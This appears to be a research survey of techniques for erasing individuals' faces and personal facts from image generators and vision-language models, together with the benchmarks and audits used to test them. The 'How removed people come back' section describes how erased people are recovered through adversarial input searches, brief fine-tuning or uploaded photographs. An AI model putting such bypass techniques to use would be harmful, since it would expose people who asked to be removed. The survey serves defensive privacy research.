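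This loss does not require the replacement picture to show a person, and it does nothing to preserve how the model responds to other people's names. Lu and colleagues found that after ESD had removed many celebrities, prompts naming them often produced pictures without a face.

ESD has two versions. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u changes the rest of the network. The choice of version affects how easily the erased concept returns.

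### Solving for new weights

Unified Concept Editing (UCE), the method of Gandikota and colleagues, replaces this training with a calculation that takes less than a minute. The developer lists the concepts to erase, E, and those to preserve, P, and chooses a harmless substitute c_i* for each erased concept c_i. The substitute for an artist's name could be "art", and for an actress it could be "a person". The new matrix W minimises

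$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-W^{\mathrm{old}}c_i^*\rVert^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W^{\mathrm{old}}c_j\rVert^2$$

The first sum makes the layer treat the actress's name as it used to treat "a person". The second penalises any change in how it treats the preserved names. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives the solution directly:

$$W=\Big(\sum_{E}W^{\mathrm{old}}c_i^*c_i^{\top}+\sum_{P}W^{\mathrm{old}}c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{E}c_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_{P}c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

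The method applies the same calculation to W_k and W_v.

How well this works depends on how much the embeddings overlap. If an erased name and a preserved name have perpendicular embeddings, W can erase one and preserve the other exactly. At the other extreme, suppose both embeddings are the single number 1, the old weight is 1 and the substitute's value is 0. The best W is 0.5, which half erases one person and half damages the other. Real names fall somewhere between these extremes. The inverse exists only if the listed embeddings together span every dimension, so a later form of the objective adds a third term. According to *Empty SPACE* (2026), this term guarantees the inverse exists and also helps preserve other concepts.

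Gandikota and colleagues tested how many artists' styles UCE could remove at once, using FID, which compares generated images statistically with real ones (lower is better). The unedited model scored 14.5. After 100 removals the score was still 15.1, but after 500 it was 72.4. Lu and colleagues found a lower limit for celebrities, with UCE quickly getting worse at preserving the people it was supposed to leave unchanged after more than ten removals.

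### Removing 100 celebrities with MACE

MACE aims to remove many people at once and works in three stages. The first applies a calculation like UCE's to the words around the name. In "a photo of Bill Clinton", it changes how the network processes "a photo of" so that these words no longer carry information about him.

The second stage deals with the name itself. For each person, the unedited model generates eight pictures, and a segmentation program marks the area M that the person occupies. Training then adjusts a small set of added weights to reduce

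$$\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{\ell}\lVert A^{i}_{t,\ell}\odot M\rVert^2$$

where S is the set of tokens in the name and A is the map of how strongly each region of the picture attends to token i at layer ℓ and step t. The symbol ⊙ means that only the marked area counts. Training concentrates on the later steps, where one Bill starts to look different from another. The third stage merges the 100 sets of added weights into one matrix by solving another least-squares problem.

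Lu and colleagues measured the result with GIPHY's celebrity-recognition classifier. It recognised the 100 people to be removed in 96.5% of the unedited model's pictures and in 4.3% after the edit. For 100 other celebrities, recognition fell from 93.9% to 84.6%. Much of this performance came from the focus on later steps. Without it, the classifier still recognised the removed people 18.7% of the time and the others only 61.8% of the time. Simply averaging the added weights removed the 100 people almost completely but cut recognition of the others to 32.2%.

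Performance declined as the number of removals rose from ten to 100, and the researchers expect this to be a problem for anyone who needs to remove thousands of people.

### Autoencoders and RAZOR

*Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (Tian, Nan and colleagues, 2025) places a sparse autoencoder inside the text encoder and leaves the denoising network unchanged. For each name to remove, its method, Interpret-then-Deactivate (ItD), finds the features that respond most strongly, drops any that also respond to names on a retain list, and weakens the rest. If "Bill Clinton" is to be removed and "Bill Murray" is on the retain list, ItD does not weaken a "Bill" feature that the two names share.

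ItD alters an embedding only when it detects a target name. The autoencoder reconstructed embeddings of the target names more accurately than other text, so a low reconstruction error indicates a target. The table shows how often the GIPHY classifier recognised people after each method had removed 50 celebrities. With no edit, the classifier recognised the retained people 89.1% of the time.

| Method | 50 removed people | 100 retained people |
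|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 7.3% | 10.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| MACE | 3.3% | 84.6% |
| ItD | 0.0% | 89.1% |

AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder to withstand prompts designed to bring a removed concept back. Like ESD-x, it removed the people it was supposed to retain along with the targets. ItD matches the unedited model's score on the retained people because it leaves prompts for them unaltered. This is useful to a company that runs a generator as a service, but ItD acts largely as a filter for names, and the generator still contains the information about the 50 faces.

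*SAeUron* (2025) instead applies an autoencoder inside the denoising network, which slows generation by about 10%. It removes concepts less accurately if they were absent from the autoencoder's training data, as a private individual often would be.

Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, tried to prevent users who have the model's files from detaching the autoencoder, as they can with SAeUron and SAUCE. Their method, BLOCK, works on the newer generators Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux and Infinity, in which all text information passes through a narrow layer on its way to the image network. It replaces that layer with a similar network of separable features and disables the unwanted ones. Users can't simply delete the new layer, because the generator can't run without it, but anyone who kept a copy of the original release could put the old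 layer back. The researchers tested BLOCK on artistic styles and objects, not people.

Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *RAZOR*, extend SLUG's single-layer edit to several layers. They combine its measures of importance and alignment into one score for each layer:

$$\phi(\ell)=\frac{\lVert g_f\rVert}{\lVert\theta_\ell\rVert+\varepsilon}\,\big(1-\cos(g_f,g_r)\big)^{\alpha}$$

where g_f and g_r are again the forget and retain gradients, ε prevents division by zero, and α sets how much the alignment counts. With α at 1, a layer whose two gradients have a cosine of 0.8 scores a fifth as much as an equally important layer whose gradients are perpendicular. RAZOR edits the layers above a threshold and adds more, one at a time, if the concept survives.

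RAZOR edits Stable Diffusion's text encoder. Removing a concept from version 1.5 took 78 seconds, compared with 39 for SLUG and more than 6,000 for ESD. RAZOR scored higher than SLUG at removing styles and objects and at preserving other content. For removing people from Stable Diffusion, the only evidence is sample pictures. The measurements on named people come from the question-answering model LLaVA-1.6, where average recognition of ten celebrities fell from 97.3% to 2.2% and a perception score fell from 1,454 to 1,319. Ranjan and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether RAZOR withstands attempts to recover a removed concept.

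### What a celebrity classifier misses

A classifier can fail to recognise a person because the picture contains no face. *TEA* (2026) therefore also reports how often a face appears. With up to ten celebrities removed, its own method still produced a face in at least 96.8% of pictures and UCE in more than 98%, so their low recognition scores do reflect a loss of likeness. ESD often produces no face, so its recognition score alone would be misleading.

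The classifier also covers only the people it was trained to recognise, so it can't test whether a private person has been removed. Its output for each person is only yes or no, and a picture it no longer recognises as an actress might still remind viewers of her. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) uses a vision-language model to rate resemblance from 0 to 4, which can register a partial likeness. However, such models vary widely in how well they recognise faces, which is a weakness of this method.

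Tests may also understate side effects. Tian and colleagues' comparison measured them on 100 celebrities the models were meant to retain. The competing methods had used those celebrities' names to limit damage, and ItD's autoencoder had trained on the same names, so other celebrities could fare worse.

*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) attributes such damage to how much structure all faces share. Removing Bruce Lee with its method, CARE, changed pictures of Marilyn Monroe, Melania Trump, Anne Hathaway and Tom Cruise less than removing him with an earlier method, AdaVD. Cruise's pictures changed most with both methods. This may be because he was the only man among the four, but four people are too few to tell.

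Video generators show the same trade-off. *EraseSAE* (2026) reports that one competing method left Donald Trump recognisable in 3% of cases but preserved other people with only 52.1% accuracy.

Removing one person is harder still when the prompt also names someone to keep. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tests such prompts, and most of the methods it compares either altered the whole picture or failed to remove the target.

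### How removed people come back

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tested whether seven early erasure methods had removed more than the response to a name. They applied each method to Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie, then used example photographs to search for an artificial input, matching no real word, that would make the edited model draw the person again. The search did not change the model's weights.

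Before the edits, the GIPHY classifier recognised the two actors in 90.9% of pictures. After the edits, it recognised them in an average of 8.2% across the methods, but the artificial inputs raised that average to 67.1%. With UCE, the inputs raised recognition from zero to 62.3%.

This could mean that the search taught the model a new face instead of recovering an old one. Pham and colleagues tested this by running the search on concepts that Stable Diffusion had probably never learned, and on two small models of handwritten digits, one of them trained without one of the digits. The search worked much worse when the concept was missing from the training data. The inputs they had found also worked in the original, unedited model. They concluded that the methods had mostly filtered the input and that the likeness was still in the weights.

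Later methods resist this kind of search better, but they leave the model worse at drawing unrelated concepts. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish between methods that steer the model away from a concept and methods that make it less able to draw the concept at all. They tested the removal of ten objects and three artistic styles. After UCE, a similar search raised recognition of the removed concepts from 4.4% to 71.2%. After STEREO, a method that trains against such searches, recognition rose only from zero to 6.3%. But recognition of unrelated concepts was 75.0% with UCE and 52.8% with STEREO.

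A method can also pass one of these tests and fail another. When the researchers let the unedited model begin a picture and the STEREO model finish it, the removed concept was recognisable in up to 21.2% of cases. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) searched for starting noise from which an edited model would reproduce an image of the removed concept. It found such noise for many methods, and the model could plausibly have drawn that noise by chance.

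Brief further training can also restore a concept. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) trained small additions to six edited models on pictures in the style of Van Gogh. Afterwards, the style was recognisable in at least 81.5% of pictures from five of the models, including those edited with ESD and UCE, but in only 27.5% from AdvUnlearn. Some of AdvUnlearn's resistance may come from general damage, since in Tian and colleagues' comparison it also made nearly all the celebrities it was meant to retain unrecognisable. Separating recovery from ordinary learning would require giving the same training to a model that had never learned the style.

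How easily a concept returns depends partly on which weights the removal changed. In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), further training on 50 images restored a model's ability to depict golf balls, which ESD-u had removed. Van Gogh's style took more images to return after ESD-u and did not return after ESD-x. According to the paper, concepts return after ESD-u because standard fine-tuning updates the same weights that ESD-u changed. The paper also suggests that objects return sooner than styles because the network stores them in fewer weights. Whether faces behave more like objects or styles in this respect is an open question.

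### Starting from a photograph

All these methods try to control what happens when a user types a name. Many generators and editors also accept a picture. In the editing model that *AnyEdit* (2024) describes, the supplied picture has its own cross-attention layers, with separate keys K′ and values V′, and the model adds their output to that of the text:

$$Z=\mathrm{softmax}\!\Big(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\Big)V+\mathrm{softmax}\!\Big(\frac{QK'^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\Big)V'$$

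Here Q holds the queries and d is the length of a key. UCE, MACE and ESD-x change how the network computes K and V from the text, while ItD, BLOCK and RAZOR act on the text before K and V are computed. None of these edits changes the second term, so a user can still upload an actress's photograph and type "this woman on a beach", which gives the model her face without her name.

Retraining from scratch without any pictures of her would not prevent this either. An image editor has to handle strangers' faces, because most of its users upload pictures of people who were not in its training data. If it represents those faces in a shared face space like the one described earlier, deleting the features that describe her would affect everyone else too. Users can also train a generator briefly on a few photographs of a person. Pham and colleagues recovered removed celebrities by adapting a search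 that began as a tool of this kind, for adding a user's own subjects to a model.

For a private individual, the photograph is the more important route to a likeness. A generator may never have learned to connect her name with her face, so removing the name would achieve little, and anyone with her picture could still make a fake of her, including a sexualised one. Concept erasure is more useful to celebrities, whose names alone are enough to produce a recognisable image.

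A company that runs an editor on its own servers can check uploads and results against a list of people who have objected, but it has to store a description of each person's face to do so. Lu and colleagues note in *MACE* that users with the model's code can bypass such filters. They also mention cloaking, which means making tiny changes to photographs before posting them so that a model trained on them can't learn to imitate them. Cloaking doesn't help with pictures already online.

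## Does passing a forgetting test mean the person is gone?

After removing a celebrity from an image generator, researchers can look at its pictures to see whether her face still appears. A wrong answer from a question-answering model is harder to interpret, because the model may have lost the fact, may still store it without outputting it, or may never have learned it. Most researchers therefore test on fictional people, because they can train the model on the facts first.

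### Teaching a model invented people

The usual design comes from TOFU, a 2024 test that asks language models about 200 invented authors. For vision-language models, researchers write a profile and generate a face for each invented person, then fine-tune an existing model on questions and answers about all of them. They then choose some of the people to remove, often 5 or 10%, apply a removal method, and ask the model about both the removed people and the rest.

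With this design, training a comparison model on everyone except the forgotten people also takes little compute. It needs only one more round of fine-tuning, whereas SALMUBench needed two full training runs of CLIP for a comparison of this kind. The comparison model shows how many questions a model can answer correctly by guessing.

Liu and colleagues built MLLMU-Bench because similar earlier privacy tests covered only text. Half of its questions come with a picture. A separate test set shows the forgotten people in new poses and rewords the questions, to catch methods that only suppress a particular photograph or phrase. On that set, simply instructing LLaVA not to reveal private information lowered multiple-choice accuracy from 47.9% to 44.9%, while gradient ascent lowered it to 38.4%.

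*CLEAR* (Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues, 2024) added faces to the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark to test whether a method removes both the face and the biography. Its forget score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. LLaVA scored 0.35 after learning about the authors, and a comparison model that had not learned about them scored 0.19, so more than half of LLaVA's score required no knowledge of them. Gradient ascent and three other methods reached 0.00, but they also reduced the score to 0.00 for authors the model was supposed to remember.

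CLEAR also measures "forget quality", which is how statistically similar an edited model's answers are to the comparison model's. LLaVA scored 0.85 before any removal, and no removal method scored higher, so an unedited model could match the best result.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset*, objected that earlier work had removed targets such as Van Gogh and Facebook, which raise no privacy concern. Their benchmark, FIUBench, pairs 400 generated faces with addresses, health records and criminal histories. It also includes two attacks on the edited model. The first rewords each question three times. The second checks the probabilities of the least likely tokens in an answer, because a model that has memorised the answer should assign even those tokens a high probability.

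Refusal training appeared to work until the second attack. A small LLaVA model trained to refuse gave only 6.9% of the private keywords, and 6.8% when the researchers reworded the questions. The comparison model gave 13.3% and 14.7%. But the refusing model scored 64.2 on the token test, against 12.3 for the comparison model, and Ma and colleagues concluded that the private knowledge was still there. There is some doubt about this conclusion, because they describe the test as using the "generated answer". If that means the edited model's own output, a well-practised refusal could also score high, because it would have no surprising tokens.

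### People the model never learned

A model can pass a forgetting test because it never learned the person. In *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaVA on the invented people in MLLMU-Bench and FIUBench, then prompted it with each face and the words "The name of the person in the image is". The model gave the right name a very low probability, far lower than it gave the names of 20 real public figures it already recognized. Any later failure to name the invented people would still have counted as successful forgetting. Similarly, in Liu and colleagues' own results, before any removal, LLaVA correctly filled in only 25.8% of the blanks about the people to be forgotten.

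Kwon and colleagues identified two causes. There were too few questions about each person, and most showed a face without giving the name, so the model had to learn the person's identity and other facts about them at the same time. In experiments with one invented person, recall improved as they raised the number of questions from 20, although signs of overfitting appeared at 180. Recall was best when 70% of the questions gave the name.

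Their benchmark, ReMem, uses this method, with 100 pictures and 100 questions for each of 20 people. Fine-tuning on it raised LLaVA's share of exactly correct answers from 13.3% to 91.5%. On new photographs with new wording, the fine-tuned model's share was 81.3%.

Models can learn the people in the older benchmarks, though. Ma and colleagues reported that their small LLaVA model scored 85.8 out of 100, as judged by another model, after learning about the FIUBench people. Before removal, Ko and colleagues' Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered 84% of picture questions about the MLLMU-Bench people it was meant to forget. Whether a model learns the people depends on the model and its training as well as the questions, so a forgetting score means little without the score before removal.

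ReMem also shows why a test needs new photographs. After negative preference optimisation, LLaVA gave exact answers to 21.8% of the questions used in the removal when they included the person's name, but to 32.1% when the photographs and wording were new. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* that many benchmarks, including CLEAR and FIUBench, test forgetting on the same examples that the method trained on.

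Another of ReMem's measures is less useful. It ranks the true answer, such as the person's job, among all n values of that kind in the data, by how probable the model finds each one:

$$\text{Exposure}=\frac{n-\text{rank}}{n-1}\times 100$$

A score of 100 means that the true answer ranked first, and random ranking would give 50 on average. After negative preference optimisation, LLaVA scored about 52 on questions with names, which Kwon and colleagues read as a warning that the information might only be masked. But Lee and colleagues measured only 56.9 before any removal, when LLaVA answered 93.3% of the questions exactly. Since the score was near chance even when the model clearly had the knowledge, a small fall after removal is weak evidence of whether the information is gone or only masked.

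| Benchmark | Invented people | Pictures of each in training | Test material | Fault it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLLMU-Bench | 500 | 1 | 20,754 multiple-choice, open and fill-in questions, some about 153 celebrities | Earlier tests covered only text |
| CLEAR | 200 | About 19 | 4,000 text questions, 3,770 captioned pictures | No open test of both face and biography |
| FIUBench | 400 | 1 | 8,000 open questions about private details | Targets were not private, and nobody attacked the edited models |
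| ReMem | 20 | 100 | 2,560 samples, with and without names | Models had not learned the people |

### IDUnlearn-Bench

Even if a model has learned the people properly, a test can use too few ways of asking about them. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* introduces IDUnlearn-Bench, a benchmark of 60 invented people expanded from profiles in Sun and colleagues' MultiPriv. Each person has 25 attributes and about 24 images, including six of the face, four of fingerprints, and documents such as medical and travel records. Some records connect one person to another, for example as friends.

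The models learn from 10,050 direct questions, such as "Who is this person?" asked with a photograph. The test has 4,860 separate questions, 81 for each person, divided into four families.

| Family | Questions per person | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute access | 42 | Give a fact from a name, face or fingerprint |
| Identity access | 22 | Give the name from a fact, document or picture |
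| Identity binding | 8 | Say whether two items belong to the same person |
| Identity reconstruction | 9 | Combine clues to work out a related person or a relationship |

The researchers tested seven methods on three sizes of Qwen3-VL, two of LLaVA-1.5 and one Llama 3.2 model, removing either one person or five. The methods were gradient ascent, gradient difference, a KL penalty, negative preference optimisation, MANU, MMUnlearner and R2MU, originally a method for reasoning models. MMUnlearner had three versions, which changed the language weights, the vision weights or both.

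Most methods either barely lowered accuracy on the people to be forgotten or lowered it sharply for everyone. On Qwen3-VL-8B, with five people to forget, four of the seven methods left accuracy on those people's attributes above 90%. R2MU cut it to 8.6%, but also cut accuracy on the retained people from 100% to 8.2%. MMUnlearner was best at lowering accuracy on the forgotten people while preserving it on the retained people. On the 4B model, its language version left accuracy at 44.8% for forgotten people's attributes and 93.7% for retained people's.

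The weak results may partly reflect the settings. Each method made one pass through the data, mostly at the same learning rate. Chew and colleagues found that changing the learning rate can change which method works better. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a KL penalty had no visible effect on LLaVA and RMU clearly outperformed it, but at 5 × 10⁻⁵ the KL penalty worked much better than RMU.

### Asking the question backwards

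IDUnlearn-Bench tests facts with forward questions, which give the person and request an attribute such as an ID number, and reverse questions, which give the attribute and request the person. For the facts that each model knew in both directions before the removal, the paper counts how many the model still knew in each direction afterward.

After the language version of MMUnlearner, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 4% of the forward questions and 60% of the reverse ones. The 4B model answered 40% and 100%, and the 2B model 17% and 67%. Someone who asked the 8B model for a woman's ID number usually wouldn't get it, but someone who already had the number might still be able to get her name from the model.

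A likely reason is that the method trained on direct questions, much as the models had when they learned the facts. This makes the ID number less probable after the name, but does not directly make the name less probable after the ID number. LLaVA-1.5-7B was an exception, losing all of these facts in the reverse direction but keeping 20% of them in the forward direction.

The 8B figures fit a sample of 25 facts, of which the model recalled one forwards and 15 backwards. Some of those 15 may not require any memory of the person. Of all 110 identity questions about the five forgotten people, the edited model answered 22 correctly. The model that had never learned about them still answered 15 correctly, perhaps because some documents show a name that any model can read. The paper doesn't report that model's score on the 25 facts alone, so the 60% recalled backwards is best treated as an upper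 limit on what survived.

Changing the cue can also bring a fact back. After the same removal, questions that used the person's name recovered 25% of the attributes the 2B model could previously give, compared with 55% for questions that used a face and 41% for a fingerprint. At least one of the three cues worked for 71% of the attributes. Someone trying to recover a fact would probably try several cues, but three attempts also raise the chance of a correct guess.

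### What the untrained model scores

The paper reports the share of questions that a model still answers correctly after removal, but some of these answers don't depend on what it learned. A simple correction is to ask how much of the improvement from training is left:

$$\text{share left}=\frac{s_{\text{after}}-s_{\text{untrained}}}{s_{\text{before}}-s_{\text{untrained}}}$$

Here s is the score on questions about the forgotten people. A value of 0 means that the edited model does no better than one that was never trained on them, and 100% means that the removal achieved nothing. The table shows this value for the language version of MMUnlearner after it removed five people.

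| Model | Questions | Untrained | Before removal | After removal | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Attributes | 10.5% | 98.6% | 44.8% | 39% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Identity | 20.9% | 70.0% | 49.1% | 57% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Reconstruction | 24.4% | 71.1% | 75.6% | 110% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Attributes | 8.1% | 98.6% | 14.3% | 7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Identity | 13.6% | 70.0% | 20.0% | 11% |
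| Qwen3-VL-8B | Reconstruction | 28.9% | 71.1% | 33.3% | 11% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Attributes | 13.3% | 98.6% | 42.4% | 34% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Identity | 29.1% | 70.0% | 11.8% | Below 0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Reconstruction | 62.2% | 75.6% | 13.3% | Below 0 |

The researchers concluded that a person can often still be reconstructed after direct questions fail. The 4B model's results support this, since it lost more than half of what it had learned about attributes but none of its ability to answer reconstruction questions. The 8B model scored 33.3% on reconstruction and 14.3% on attributes, but this doesn't support the conclusion, because the untrained model scored 28.9% on reconstruction. The difference is 15 right answers against 13, out of 45 reconstruction questions about the five people.

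Qwen3-VL-8B lost a good deal of other knowledge in the process. Its accuracy on the attributes of the 55 retained people fell from 100% to 64.0%. The 4B model kept 93.7%, so the two results may differ mainly because the method damaged the 8B model more.

LLaVA went too far in the other direction, answering 13.3% of the reconstruction questions about forgotten people, compared with 62.2% for the untrained model. Its score for retained people barely changed. As with CLIPErase, this avoidance could reveal who had asked for removal.

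Qwen3-VL-2B is missing from the table because the paper gives two incompatible baselines for it. The untrained model's reconstruction score for retained people is 56.7% in the one-person experiment and 26.8% in the five-person experiment, even though the model and nearly all the questions are the same. One of the paper's main examples is that this model still scored 73.3% on reconstruction after gradient difference, which is far above a baseline of 27% but only modestly above one of 57%.

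Relationships also complicate reconstruction, because each one involves two people. If Anna Schmidt asks to be removed and her friend Maria Rodriguez does not, the data to be kept may still record the friendship under Rodriguez's profile. A method that preserves everything about Rodriguez will then preserve something about Schmidt. The same conflict would arise with real people, and a better algorithm can't settle it until someone decides whose information the friendship is.

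A model trained only on the 55 retained people would be an even better comparison than the untrained model, which has learned nothing about them either. Across the MMUnlearner experiments, the models could still give a forgotten person's medication by at least one route 98.7% of the time, but their ID number only 30.7% of the time. The correct medication was "None" for 41 of the 60 people, so a model trained only on the retained people would learn to guess "None" and would usually be right. The researchers trained such models to use as a reference in their version of negative preference optimisation, but did not report the models' scores.

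Gender survived in 100% of cases, but this may be partly due to the scoring rule. The program accepts any response that contains the correct answer, so it counts "female" as correct when the answer is "male".

### Did removal make photographs easier to link?

The paper also reports that removal can increase a privacy risk. Each binding question presents the model with two items, such as two photographs or a face and a document, and asks whether they belong to the same person. On Qwen3-VL-2B, the language version of MMUnlearner raised the score on these questions for forgotten people from 42.5% to 92.5%, while their attributes became harder to obtain. The researchers inferred that the model had become better at confirming that two items belonged to the same person.

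But every pair in the test did belong to the same person, so the right answer was always "yes". A model's ability to link items depends on the difference between two rates:

$$\Pr(\text{yes}\mid\text{same person})-\Pr(\text{yes}\mid\text{different people})$$

IDUnlearn-Bench measures only how often the model says "yes" to pairs from the same person. The edited model did so 92.5% of the time, but if it also said "yes" to 90% of pairs from different people, that score would reflect almost no ability to tell people apart.

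There is some reason to suspect this, because the same 2B model's binding score for retained people also rose, from 34.1% to 73.6%, and a general drift towards "yes" would produce both increases. The researchers recognised the problem in LLaVA, where the untrained 7B model answered "yes" to all 480 binding questions, and left the LLaVA models out of their conclusions about binding. The untrained Qwen models almost never answered "yes", but fine-tuning and unlearning could have made them more likely to.

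On Qwen3-VL-8B, the score rose from 65.0% to 77.5% for forgotten people but fell from 52.3% to 30.2% for retained people, which a general drift doesn't explain. But the increase is five more correct answers out of 40, and the other two versions of MMUnlearner lowered the forgotten people's score to 35% and 10%. Adding pairs from different people would show whether linking had really become easier.

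### From invented people to real ones

Like Ko and colleagues' study, IDUnlearn-Bench added tidy profiles to models that had already finished their main training. It also froze the image encoder and projector, so everything the models learned about the invented people went into the language model, whereas some knowledge of real celebrities is probably in the image encoder.

Several comparisons suggest that real people are harder to remove than invented ones. Chew and colleagues applied negative preference optimisation with identical settings to real and invented faces, and did the same for landmarks. In both LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, knowledge of the invented faces and landmarks collapsed during the first pass through the data, while knowledge of the real ones declined much more slowly. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024), a text-only study, found a similar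 difference between invented people and celebrities in Llama 2.

In *PULSE* (2025), Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues removed 50 invented people from a 13-billion-weight LLaVA model and, separately, 20 celebrities it recognized well. Removing the invented people lowered the model's score on a general test of vision and reasoning by at most about 10%, while removing the celebrities lowered it by more than 90%. *PULSE* states that the experiments with invented people used LoRA, but doesn't state whether the celebrity experiments did. If the celebrity experiments changed the full weights instead, part of the damage may come from that procedure.

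Kawakami and colleagues also removed the 50 invented people from the model in five successive batches. By the end, the model had lost almost all its general ability, which a single removal would not have revealed.

Chew and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for why knowledge from the original training should cost more to remove. For facts added by fine-tuning, a developer can restore the earlier weights and lose nothing that the model knew before. For facts from the original training, suppose that the score on the target has to fall by γ. Under their assumptions, the loss on other subjects is at least

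$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2}-\frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}$$

where K, μ and ε₀ are constants. A bound of this form follows if K limits how fast the target score can change as the weights move, so that the weights have to move a distance of at least γ/K, and if moving them a distance d costs other subjects at least μd²/2 − ε₀d. The second condition does most of the work. It means that any large enough change to the weights does harm, whatever its direction, yet the aim of a selective method is to find a direction that does little. The argument explains why entangled knowledge would be costly to remove, but the experiments have to show how entangled it is.

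Careful tuning improves the results on real subjects. Chew and colleagues tuned each of nine methods and tested them on new examples from four collections of real subjects, not all of them people. With SCRUB, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on picture questions fell from 88.8% to 3.1% for forgotten subjects, but only from 86.7% to 84.1% for retained ones. When the questions named the subject instead of showing a picture, accuracy on forgotten subjects was still 41.2%. With the best method for LLaVA, the model failed both kinds of question about forgotten subjects, but its accuracy on picture questions about retained subjects fell from 72.3% to 48.5%.

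Other researchers are also testing removal on real people. *PPU-Bench* (2026) uses 500 public figures, chosen because models are likely to know them already, and tests whether a method can remove part of a profile. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) uses one image of each subject for removal and a different one for testing. It also includes 3,398 two-step questions, in which a removed fact might be recovered through a related one. *PRMU* (2026) tests removal without the original training data, which an outside developer would not have. It finds that existing methods have trouble removing the target without damaging other knowledge.

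Tests on real people lack the main advantage of tests on invented people, which is a comparison model that takes little compute to train. Researchers also don't know everything a model learned about a celebrity, or which pages it learned from. They can ask the model many questions, but they can't list every fact it should have forgotten.

Tests on invented people are therefore most informative when a method fails. A method that can't remove an invented person, whom the model learned about recently and from a tidy set of questions, will probably do no better with someone whose name and face appear throughout the original training data. Success is much weaker evidence that the method would work on real people. Because researchers know exactly what the model should and should not be able to answer about invented people, they can also use these cases to find flaws in the tests themselves, such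 as a score that rises when the model says "yes" to everything.

Neither design clearly covers private individuals. If a model learned about a local journalist from a few dozen captioned photographs online, it did so during its original training, as it did with celebrities, so the results for invented people may not apply to her. But researchers choose celebrities because they can first confirm that the model has learned about them, and they may be unable to confirm this for her.

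## Can anyone verify that a person has been erased?

To check a removal, someone has to know what the model would have been like without the person. The usual reference is a model retrained without that person's data. But training involves chance, such as in the starting weights and the order of the examples, so two models retrained this way would differ. The strict standard therefore compares the probabilities of all the models that removal could produce with those of all the models that retraining could produce.

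### The strict standard

Let A be the training procedure, D the training data, D_f the forget set and U the unlearning procedure. Exact unlearning requires that

$$U\big(A(D),D,D_f\big)\ \overset{d}{=}\ A(D\setminus D_f)$$

where the sign means that both sides have the same probability distribution. Retraining satisfies this automatically. Approximate unlearning allows a difference, which Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, measure with two numbers, ε and δ. If M_u is the unlearned model and M_r is a model from a reference procedure that uses only the remaining data, every set S of possible models must satisfy

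$$\Pr[M_u\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M_r\in S]+\delta$$

and the same inequality with M_u and M_r exchanged. S could be, for instance, all the models that name a certain actress from a certain photograph. If 10% of the reference models would do so by luck, then with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0 the share of unlearned models that do so has to lie between about 9 and 11%. With ε = 5, it could be as high as 99%.

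Nobody can directly verify that a person has been erased from a large model. The provider has only one unlearned model, and estimating probabilities would take many. Retraining even one model for comparison takes a lot of compute, as it did for SALMUBench's two CLIP models. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) acknowledges that definitions based on a retrained model generally can't be audited.

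Sarmasarkar and colleagues found a way to test claims of erasure on small models. In each run, they trained an image classifier on the retained data plus a random half of 4,500 candidate images, then used an unlearning method to remove that half. An auditor who saw only the resulting model had to guess which candidate images had been in the removed half. If the method worked, the guesses would be right about half the time, and a higher success rate puts a lower bound on ε. Testing each of the common methods took 60 runs of training and unlearning.

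Gradient ascent followed by further training on the retained images had an ε of at least 79.5, which is effectively no guarantee. The lower bound for the same method was only 0.17 on a small model trained on Shakespeare's plays, so a good result on one model is little evidence of a good result on another. The worst result, 142.5, came from a method whose mathematical guarantee holds only for a simpler class of models than neural networks.

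Two methods whose guarantees did apply passed the audit, though the audit's bound for one of them was near zero even when its guarantee was as weak as an ε of 100,000. The audit can refute a claim of unlearning, but a pass may mean only that the auditor's guesses were not good enough.

### Trying to bring three celebrities back

With large models, researchers instead try to recover what a method was supposed to remove. Lin and colleagues used 13 methods to try to remove Alex Ferguson, Chris Christie and George Osborne from Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They tested each edited model on 100 new photographs of each man, and on 700 photographs of the seven public figures it was supposed to still recognize. They asked for the person's name, asked yes-or-no questions that included the name, and asked open questions with a hint, such as that Ferguson was a veteran football coach.

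| Method | Forgotten people named | Named after a hint | Confirmed in yes-or-no questions | Retained people named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 89.7% | 98.0% | 81.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MMUnlearner | 0.0% | 0.0% | 41.0% | 86.9% |
| HFRU | 0.3% | 0.3% | 4.0% | 99.1% |
| SLUG | 4.3% | 32.7% | 88.7% | 21.3% |

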